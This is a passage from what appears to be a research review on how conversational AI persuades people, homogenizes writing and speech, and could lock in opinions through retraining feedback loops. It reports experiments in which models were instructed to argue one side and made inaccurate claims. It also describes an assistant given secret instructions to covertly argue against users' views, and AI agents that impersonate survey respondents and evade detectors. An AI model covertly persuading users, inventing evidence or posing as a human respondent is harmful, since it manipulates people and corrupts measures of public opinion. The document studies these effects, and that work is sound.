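### Conversations designed to persuade

Direct conversations about politics can have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments covering 19 models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. On average, the conversation moved opinion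 by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more effective than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Of the eight strategies the researchers tested, presenting facts, or claims that appeared factual, changed opinion the most. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the user added less than half a point.

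The extra claims were less reliable. For example, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to make the models persuasive, since telling one model to invent information did not increase its effect. But people didn't seem to discount false claims much either. People must respond to evidence if public opinion is to change for good reasons, but the people in these experiments couldn't always tell whether the apparent evidence was true.

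Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much these techniques matter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 people and found that Hackenburg's instruction to use information made some models more persuasive and others less. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

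Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, chatbot conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points, with both effects measured against people who watched an unrelated video. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 points for an advertisement in an earlier experiment. Chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, so part of their advantage may come from making a longer case. The researchers measured opinion only immediately afterwards.

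Voters' views of candidates are harder to change than their views of policies, at least when they already know the candidates well. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports on an experiment in *Nature* by David Rand of MIT and colleagues. In late summer 2024, they had more than 2,300 Americans chat for about six minutes with a model supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump model moved almost 4 points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved about 2.3 points toward her. The effects were weaker but still visible a month later. When the team repeated the experiment before elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the shifts were about 10 points.

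Talking with a model that supported a person's own candidate had little effect. This is consistent with the earlier example of car-free streets, which assumed that only people who heard the opposing case changed their views.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and conversation styles, and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most action, such as signing a petition. Conversations full of information changed attitudes but had little effect on behavior. Polls would pick up the change in attitudes, but it would reach a model through new text only if people acted on their views by writing. A model trained on polls could therefore be exposed to quite a different amount of a model's influence than one trained on new text.

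### Persuasion fades, and ordinary use offers few openings

A change in opinion has to last until the next measurement to influence the next model. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 participants 5 to 10 months after a conversation with an AI or a skilled human persuader. About 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more money to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

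In the small experiment on moral judgments, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the persuasive chatbot's effect was still present after two weeks but had hardly grown. The shifts were larger by then, but scores also rose after conversations with a neutral chatbot. The difference between the two chatbots on the study's index of persuasion went from 0.107 to 0.128.

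Most of these studies paid people to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks in which participants got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups:

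- One group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A control group used the assistant without those instructions.
- The remaining participants also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

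Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was about zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated effects were 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The main reason for the difference was that basic income rarely came up, although participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive assistant had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all groups, but 40% of the people with the persuasive assistant still never saw it mention basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would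 be only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were brief, and when the assistant argued against basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits first.

A matched model would give its answers when people asked for them, so it wouldn't have to slip them into other conversations. Its influence on those people might be closer to that of the open conversation. But its effect on the whole public would still depend on how many people ask, and records from Velez and colleagues' platform suggest that users bring up abortion or immigration even less often than jobs and the economy.

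### Being told what the majority thinks

A matched model that tells users what share of the public holds each opinion works much like a published poll. One experiment showed 234 Americans randomly chosen levels of public support for three policies and asked how likely they were to vote for each. Raising the support shown from 20% to 80% increased that likelihood by 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections. Only the effect for free trade agreements was statistically significant on its own. Across all three policies, the estimated effect was about 19 points for someone who had been exactly undecided and roughly zero for someone who had been certain.

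These results give a rough slope for the response curve in the theory of forecasts. A 60-point change in the reported figure moved support by 8 points on average, or about 0.14 points for each reported point. The slope was about 0.23 for free trade and about 0.31 for undecided people. All three are well below 1, the level at which repeated forecasts can stop converging. If a model overstated support by 10 points, actual support would rise by about 1.4 points, and reporting that increase in the next round would add only another 0.2.

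This estimate should be treated with caution because the researchers fitted a straight line to the responses, which could hide a sudden jump when the reported figure passes 50%. Such a jump can create several stable points. The researchers also measured support immediately after people saw the figures, and every participant saw some figure, so the experiment can't show whether reporting the true shares would leave opinion where it would have been without any report.

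Polls can also push people away from the majority. In the bandwagon effect, voters switch to a leading party, and in the underdog effect, they switch to a trailing one. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) reviews strong evidence for both. In Brazil's 2018 election, technical problems led some people to vote after the first results were out, and those voters favored the leaders. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where polls were available.

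Lammers and colleagues point out that the two effects can cancel out in the totals if a poll leads equal numbers of voters to switch in each direction. They therefore followed individuals, asking 1,007 Polish voters about their intentions a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and about their actual vote afterwards.

Voters who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, while those who cared more about an equal distribution were more likely to switch to a trailing one. The researchers then varied expertise and fairness concerns in simulated elections in the United States and the European Union, and found the same pattern. They think people who follow the majority are mostly using a rule of thumb that the majority is usually right, rather than trying to join the winners.

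This explanation matters for matched models because people may take the stated shares as evidence of which answer is correct, especially on subjects they know little about. The opposing effect may be weaker than in elections, because voters can feel that a small party deserves a fairer share of the vote, but it is less clear that they would feel the same about an unpopular opinion on trade.

### From slanted models to matched ones

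The persuasive chatbots and writing assistants in these experiments had instructions to favor one side. A matched model that gives one answer per user would argue for both sides across the population, so much of its effect on overall opinion could cancel out. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the two groups with assistants were almost equal in size, so together they resemble the users of a model matched to an evenly divided public. The average shift across both groups was only about 0.02 standard deviations in favor of social media, although each assistant moved its own users by about ten times as much.

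The shifts won't always be this balanced. In the open conversations about basic income, initial supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations toward opposition, while initial opponents moved only 0.22 toward support. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is less secure than their main result. For illustration, suppose 28% of supporters who hear the case against basic income change sides, as do 14% of opponents who hear the case for it. If private opinion is evenly split, repeatedly retraining a matched model would then reduce support to about 46%.

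A matched model might also give an answer with hardly any argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Judging faces is very different from holding a political opinion, but Krügel and colleagues found that moral advice from ChatGPT was about as effective without arguments as with them, so a brief answer may still influence people.

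The persuasion experiments allow a rough estimate of the influence weight for a model that gives each user one answer. The open conversation about basic income shifted 21% of participants' hypothetical votes, which suggests a weight of about 0.21 if everyone had such a conversation just before the poll. The table lowers this figure to account for how much the effects faded in the experiments.

| Time between conversation and poll | Share of the effect left | Implied influence weight | Source for the fading |
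|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.21 | |
| Three weeks | 60% | 0.13 | Velez and colleagues, test on social media |
| One month | 36–42% | 0.08–0.09 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| 5 to 10 months | 14% | 0.03 | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* |

If only one person in five discussed the question with the model, each weight would be a fifth as large. Measured opinion would then return to private opinion within a poll or two. In the examples with b = 0.8 or 0.95, an old majority lasted for many rounds. The fading also gives some support to the linear rule's assumption that people return to their private views between rounds. The fading is less reassuring for models that learn from user ratings, because developers can collect ratings within days, while most of the effect remains.

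The table combines different topics, models and groups of people, and it covers only the effects of a single conversation. Nobody knows whether these effects would add up over several years of regular use. People who first hear of an issue from a model may have no earlier opinion to return to, and the experiment with poll figures suggests that undecided people are the easiest to sway.

Velez and colleagues' test on social media comes closest to examining balanced answers. In the third week of their study, before the test of hidden persuasion began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They randomly instructed the assistant either to present a more positive view or to weigh the advantages and disadvantages evenly. Among 2,922 people, those given the positive assistant were 0.168 standard deviations more favorable to social media on a five-question index than those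 given the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 among the 2,504 people who answered again.

This shows that slanted and balanced answers have different effects, but not what a balanced answer does by itself, because every participant talked with an AI. The balanced assistant might have left opinions unchanged, made people less certain or moved them all in one direction. The difference is similar in size to the 0.19 to 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found between slanted assistants and no assistant on nearly the same question. That would be consistent with the balanced assistant having little effect on average, but the two experiments used different tasks, models and survey questions.

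Weighing both sides evenly also differs from matching the public's opinion shares. No experiment seems to have given people AI answers that match those shares and compared these people with others who had no AI. Such an experiment would need to track individuals as well as totals, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. It would also need to run long enough for the first effects to fade.

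## What has happened to writing and speech since chatbots spread

The persuasion experiments lasted between a few minutes and eight weeks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for much longer, so researchers can also look for effects in what people write and say in everyday life.

Chatbots could make people's writing style, the content of their writing, or their opinions more alike. Suppose 100 people write letters about car-free streets. If a chatbot polishes every letter, the style may become more alike while the arguments stay different. If it also suggests arguments, most supporters may write about clean air and hardly any about safer cycling, so the content also becomes more alike. The writers' opinions become more alike only if some of them change sides or move toward a common position. This last change matters most for the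 feedback loop, because a matched model learns what share of people hold each opinion, but nearly all the evidence concerns style and content.

### Writing styles

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, the final version of which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. About 778,000 of these came from three sources that the researchers tracked month by month: short stories on Reddit, local news on the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv.

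The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, including the proportion of distinct words and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance of these scores within each month. A fall in variance means texts have become more alike in complexity, whether or not the average text has become simpler. The researchers also used a detector to estimate how many of the texts AI had written.

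| Source | Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | Immediate change at release | Variance afterwards | Did AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 80,238 | Falling | None detected | Falling almost three times as fast | Yes |
| Reddit | 318,490 | No clear trend | None detected | Falling | Yes |
| Patch | 379,583 | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling | No |

Variance fell in all three sources after the release, but how much of the fall chatbots caused is less clear. On arXiv, variance had already been falling for years. The link with AI use on Reddit is also weaker than it looks, because the test used the previous 20 months of both series and so had to estimate 41 numbers from 62 months of data.

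The study's best-known figure, a fall in variance of 21–50%, comes from a separate test. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. The prompts were neutral, such as asking the model to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. Variance fell in nearly every combination of model, source and prompt. The main exception was Llama 3, which made the abstracts more varied when asked to correct their grammar. Because the test compares the same texts before and after editing, it is much more direct evidence that the models homogenize style.

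The rewrites mostly kept the meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. But a rewrite could score that high even if a small edit reversed a claim, like the changes Abdulhai and colleagues found in essays on self-driving cars. Also, many of the texts Sourati and colleagues used were stories or scientific abstracts, which rarely take sides on a contested question.

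Editing also removed clues about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the party of 710 members of the US Congress from their speeches. After the models rewrote the speeches, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.59 (guessing would score 0.49), and the classifiers mistook more Republicans for Democrats. A developer who estimated each party's opinions from edited text could therefore attribute some Republican views to Democrats, even if the edits didn't change the views.

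Changes in comment length can distort measures of how alike people write. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release while progressive users had not. Three months later, Liu (2026) withdrew that finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*. Longer comments scored as more alike on the original measure. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which made them look more diverse every year. When the comments stopped shrinking, the apparent trend toward diversity stopped too, which looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

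Liu then compared only comments of similar length, using all 6,056,593 comments from two political forums. The estimated shift among conservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Liu warns that a text's length also affects its proportion of different words and similar statistics. Some of the decline that Sourati and colleagues measured on Reddit, Patch and arXiv could therefore come from texts becoming more uniform in length.

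### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Unlike writers, who can paste in a chatbot's words, speakers in unscripted conversation have to come up with the words themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words typical of chatbots in podcasts. The study's current version covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026, after a classifier removed those that sounded scripted.

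Researchers studying podcasts first identified the words that GPT models add when they edit human text, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". To predict how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used words that the models neither favor nor avoid and whose use had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than predicted. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, with none in sports. Of the 36 words that the models favored most, 28 became more common. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, had already found early signs of the same change in conference talks.

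An experiment with 496 people found that a short chat with a chatbot can influence which words people use afterwards. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, for example "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

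Some of the new habits faded. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample across all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less, so it's unclear how much of the reversal came from people. Use of less notorious words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed elevated.

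These results show that people pick up language from models, but not that speech has become less varied overall. Words the models avoid did not become rarer.

### Ideas and topics

The clearest early experiment on content is *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

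Stories by people who could ask AI for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included their chances of publication. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became modestly more alike. On a 100-point scale, their similarity to the average story in their group rose by 0.87 points with one idea available and 0.72 with five, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers get less varied stories.

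How much a model makes people's writing alike may depend on how it was trained. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) found that essays on the same topic became more alike when people wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but detected no such effect with the base model GPT-3. This fits the finding by Santurkar and colleagues that training on human feedback concentrates a model's survey answers on fewer options.

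In 2023, the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to separate the tool's effect from other trends. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people with access. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, and the petitions did not attract more signatures or comments.

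The typical petition also grew from 110 words to about 164, so Liu's warning about length applies here too, and part of the 23% increase may reflect longer texts. The increase could also have happened without people petitioning for fewer causes, because the tool expanded a short description that the user had written and could have presented very different causes in similar terms.

Models can also narrow content by mentioning some subjects much more often than others. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best way to deal with climate change, wording the question 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each version. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics and compared base models from eight families with versions the developers had trained further.

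After the further training, the models mentioned renewable energy much more often. The odds of mentioning it were about 45 times as high in the larger models as in the small base models, enough to raise a topic from 5% of answers to about 70%. Changes to the economic system and social or political approaches came up less often. In answers about poverty and homelessness, training made universal basic income and job retraining more common, while reform of landlord practices and pensions nearly disappeared.

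Peter and colleagues measured models rather than people, and their questions somewhat exaggerate the narrowing because many asked for the single best solution in one sentence. Still, matching a model to survey answers wouldn't necessarily correct the narrowing. A poll can measure support for rent control only if the pollsters thought to ask about it. Jo's training on survey answers also had little visible effect on the model's replies to open questions.

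### From expression to thought

Some of the researchers who studied writing styles argue that people's thinking will also become more alike. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) note that models favor common patterns in their training data. People who write with the same few models adopt those patterns. Because people also use language to work out and justify their ideas, the article argues, their reasoning and perspectives become more alike too. Their text then trains later models, which strengthens the effect. In an interview for Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati added that people who never use a model may feel pressure to write and think like those who do.

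The step from language to thought has the least support. The article cites research showing that people who recall events together come to remember the same details, but that research studied groups of people, not models. It also cites experiments in which people produced more similar ideas with AI help. Those experiments measured ideas only while people were using the tool, and their thinking may have become as varied as before once they stopped. A study of brain activity found less engagement during AI-assisted writing, but less engagement doesn't show that people think alike.

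The experiments with slanted writing assistants are better evidence, since writing with the assistant changed attitudes more than reading a list of arguments did. But attitudes changed even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so using the assistant's wording can't explain the whole effect. A tool that only polishes sentences might therefore not change anyone's mind.

A direct test would randomly give some people a neutral editing tool for several months, then take it away and compare their reasoning and opinions with those of people who never had it. According to the article, long-term studies of this kind are lacking.

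### The missing evidence on opinions

No survey or panel study seems to have shown that chatbots have changed the spread of opinions. The British government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 UK adults about their use of chatbots for political information, and noted that evidence of effects on political beliefs is scarce. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, an analysis for the *Financial Times*, Burn-Murdoch reports that all the major chatbots steer conversations away from the most extreme positions. But the analysis tested the chatbots' answers and did not track their users' opinions.

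One experiment, *DeliberationBench* (2026), examined how far apart people's opinions were after chatbot conversations. It compared 4,088 conversations on 65 policy questions with deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue at length before answering. Average opinion moved in similar ways in both. The deliberative polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot conversations did. This result doesn't support the idea that chatbots quickly make political opinions more alike, though a single conversation is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

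Comparing opinions before and after ChatGPT's release can't show whether chatbots changed them, because other things changed as well. In Liu's corrected data, the distance between what left-wing and right-wing users wrote on the forum r/AskConservatives fell by almost 90% between 2019 and 2022. This convergence was complete before ChatGPT existed, but someone who compared only 2019 with 2025 could easily have credited it to chatbots. Liu also tried more than 2,000 other dates as the supposed turning point for the gap between conservative and progressive users, and found a larger shift at about 40% of them than at ChatGPT's release.

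The people in the data also change. Users who first posted in r/AskConservatives after ChatGPT's release wrote 73% of the forum's comments from that period, so a simple before-and-after comparison mostly compares different people. Surveys that compare chatbot users with non-users have a similar problem. If people with moderate views took up chatbots sooner, users would hold less varied opinions than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on them.

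A delayed rollout like Change.org's would avoid much of this if researchers surveyed the same people in both places before and after. Chat records such as WildChat show what people write to chatbots over time, but not what people who never use chatbots think.

### AI text in the record of public opinion

Even a well-designed comparison can fail if some of the supposedly human opinions come from a model. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. After correcting for the detectors' errors, they estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year.

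AI had written or edited text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses and local groups, but on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. A developer could collect less of this text by relying on major websites, but would miss many of the places where ordinary people write.

This matters to anyone who retrains a matched model on online text. Suppose 60% of people support car-free streets and nobody changes their mind, but a chatbot writes a quarter of the posts on the subject. If the chatbot argues for each side as often as the posts in its training data do, repeated retraining still settles at 60% in favor. But if sharpening moves the chatbot's share of arguments in favor 1.5 times as far from 50% as the share in those posts, retraining settles with 62% of posts in favor and the chatbot arguing in favor 68% of the time.

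The arithmetic is the same as for a model that changes people's opinions, except that the fraction of AI-written posts replaces the influence weight. Hardt's method, which uses successive rounds of retraining to estimate the feedback, would therefore give an influence weight of 0.25 for a chatbot that copied the shares exactly, even though it had influenced nobody. Real web pages are less clear-cut, because many of those that Visokay and colleagues counted may express a person's own view in AI-edited words.

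Surveys avoid the problem only if participants give their own answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes experiments on survey participants who use language models, and suggests tracking keystrokes and asking open-ended questions that check for attention. Suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed than others. Detection gets harder when an AI agent completes the whole survey. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a complete respondent. Combining several clues from the agents' behavior improved detection, although suitable instructions could hide any one of them.

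Filtering out all AI text would still leave human text influenced by models. Yakura and colleagues point out that people who have absorbed a model's language reproduce it without AI help, so human language no longer provides an independent reference for training. They showed this for words, but if people absorb opinions the same way, no detector could identify those opinions, because the people expressing them would sincerely hold them.

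## Simulations and chat records that test the whole loop

No study seems to have tested the whole feedback loop on a real public by retraining a model on the opinions it had changed. The two closest studies combine theory, simulations and some data from real users, and they point to opposite outcomes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who all learn from one AI will converge on the same beliefs, including false ones. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who disagree could choose different models and drive those models apart. Neither study trained a model to reproduce the share of people holding each opinion, but both are relevant to what would happen if a developer did.

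### People and an AI that count each other's beliefs as evidence

Suppose 100 people and an AI are estimating how much traffic would fall if a city closed more streets to cars. In each round, all of them take a new measurement, which is noisy but right on average. The people also see the AI's estimate, and the AI learns from theirs. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes their earlier measurements, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI learns from their increased confidence, and when the people see its next estimate, they count the same evidence again.

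In the mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, confidence takes the form of precision, which grows in proportion to the number of measurements behind an estimate. Everyone adds the precision of the estimates they receive to their own, after discounting it according to their trust in the source. If people's trust in the AI, λ₂, is 1, they accept its precision in full. If λ₂ is 0.1, they count only a tenth of it. The AI's trust in each person, λ₁, works the same way. In a group of N agents, meaning one AI and N − 1 people, the precisions in the next round are

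$$q_{AI}' = p + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q_H, \qquad q_H' = p + \lambda_2\, q_{AI}$$

Here q_H is each person's precision and p is the precision that comes from an agent's own measurements so far. Precision that travels from the people to the AI and back returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements add precision only at a steady rate. New evidence then counts for less and less, and the group settles on a wrong value. The threshold is

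$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

With 101 agents and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. The estimates still reach the truth, although the agents become overconfident along the way. Raising both trust levels to 0.11 gives 1.21 and causes lock-in, even though people still ignore 89% of the precision the AI reports.

The wrong value may be very close to the right one. According to the equations, the final estimate is a weighted average of all the measurements, with earlier rounds counting more. If 101 agents have equal trust levels, the product is 1.1, and a single measurement is typically off by 10 points, the group's final estimate is typically off by only about 0.2 points. The larger problem is that the group would hardly respond if the true value changed after the first 100 rounds, because all the later measurements together have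 less than 1% of the weight.

The threshold also depends heavily on group size. Qiu and colleagues caution that very large groups don't automatically cross it, because people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. If the AI averaged its users' precision instead of adding it up, (N − 1)λ₁ would equal 1 for any group size, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's evidence more than their own. A matched model is probably closer to this case, since it gives the same 60–40 split whether it was matched to a thousand people or a million. Its users could also avoid some of the double counting if they knew that its answers came from the public.

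### A hundred simulated people and one authority

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether population decline is good for future young generations, and another was whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

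Each simulated person held a belief of fewer than ten words. In every round, the authority read beliefs from the group and replied with a belief of its own. Each person then updated their belief according to an assigned level of trust. Another model rated each belief from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On the Ginsburg topic, the beliefs began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and the result held across eight runs.

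This simulation involved no retraining, because the authority learned the group's beliefs by reading them in its prompt. The instructions also favored the outcome. They described the authority as having expertise and the simulated people as keen to update their beliefs. They also forbade the simulated people to answer that an issue was complex, which may have pushed beliefs toward the ends of the scale. Nobody received new evidence during the 200 rounds, so the simulation can't show whether the group would have responded to it. Qiu and colleagues say they want to fill this gap.

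### Simulated people can converge without any feedback

Another reason for doubt is that when one language model simulates every person, their opinions may drift toward the model's leaning whether or not they consult an authority.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents run by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached a consensus, but their starting opinions had little influence on which one. A classical model, in which a group settles on a weighted average of its starting opinions, was right only 32% of the time about whether the agents would end up for, neutral or against, which is about the same as guessing. Even groups that began with a large majority in favor of bitcoin could turn against it, while opinion on veganism drifted toward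 support.

Opinions also become more alike when nobody tries to influence the group. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, let 30 agents with different ages, jobs and news habits read one another's posts about eight claims. The variance of their opinions fell on every claim, by 29–45%. The average opinion moved toward rejecting false claims, such as that the measles vaccine causes autism, and toward accepting well-supported ones.

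Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, also tested agents without discussion. Ten agents repeatedly answered the same survey on subsidies for electric vehicles, seeing only their own earlier answers. When Claude Opus 5 played the agents, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the agents could talk to each other, it fell to 0.16, so discussion made almost no difference. When GPT-4.1 played them, the standard deviation rose to 0.60 without discussion. The drift was weaker when the researchers gave the agents firmly committed characters, and without discussion all of these agents stayed on their original side.

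In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) statistically separated the influence of a model's default opinion from that of the other agent's arguments in conversations between pairs of agents. Across six models and 12 topics, the default opinion generally explained more of the change. The other agent mattered relatively more with GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models in the test. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some groups even settle outside the range of their starting opinions, which can't happen if agents only average the opinions they hear. But agents run by DeepSeek V3 followed classical averaging closely in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026).

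None of this proves that the agents in Qiu and colleagues' simulation converged on GPT-4.1-nano's own opinions. One could check by asking the model for its opinion on each topic and running the same agents without an authority. If the agents still reached the same opinions, the feedback would not be needed to explain the result.

Simulated people also differ from real ones in ways that make a feedback loop look stronger. *DEBATE* (2025) compared human discussion groups of four with groups played by a small Llama model. Disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among the people and by 0.33 among the simulated participants. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people changed their beliefs less than the models imitating them did. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the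 models.

Describing a real person to the model doesn't solve the problem. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave six models the demographic details and personality traits of 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments and then updated their opinions. None of the models reproduced the participants' starting opinions, and the changes they predicted from their invented starting points were also wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Models often got the direction of an effect right, but some greatly exaggerated its size, which matters in a feedback loop because the size determines whether a change grows or fades.

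Groups that include real people may keep more variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which groups of only AI agents lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better.

### What the WildChat records measure

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of chats from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their data. The version they used covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated requests. If the feedback loop narrows people's thinking, users' messages should cover a smaller range of ideas over time, and the narrowing should speed up whenever a model version trained on newer human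 data replaces an older one.

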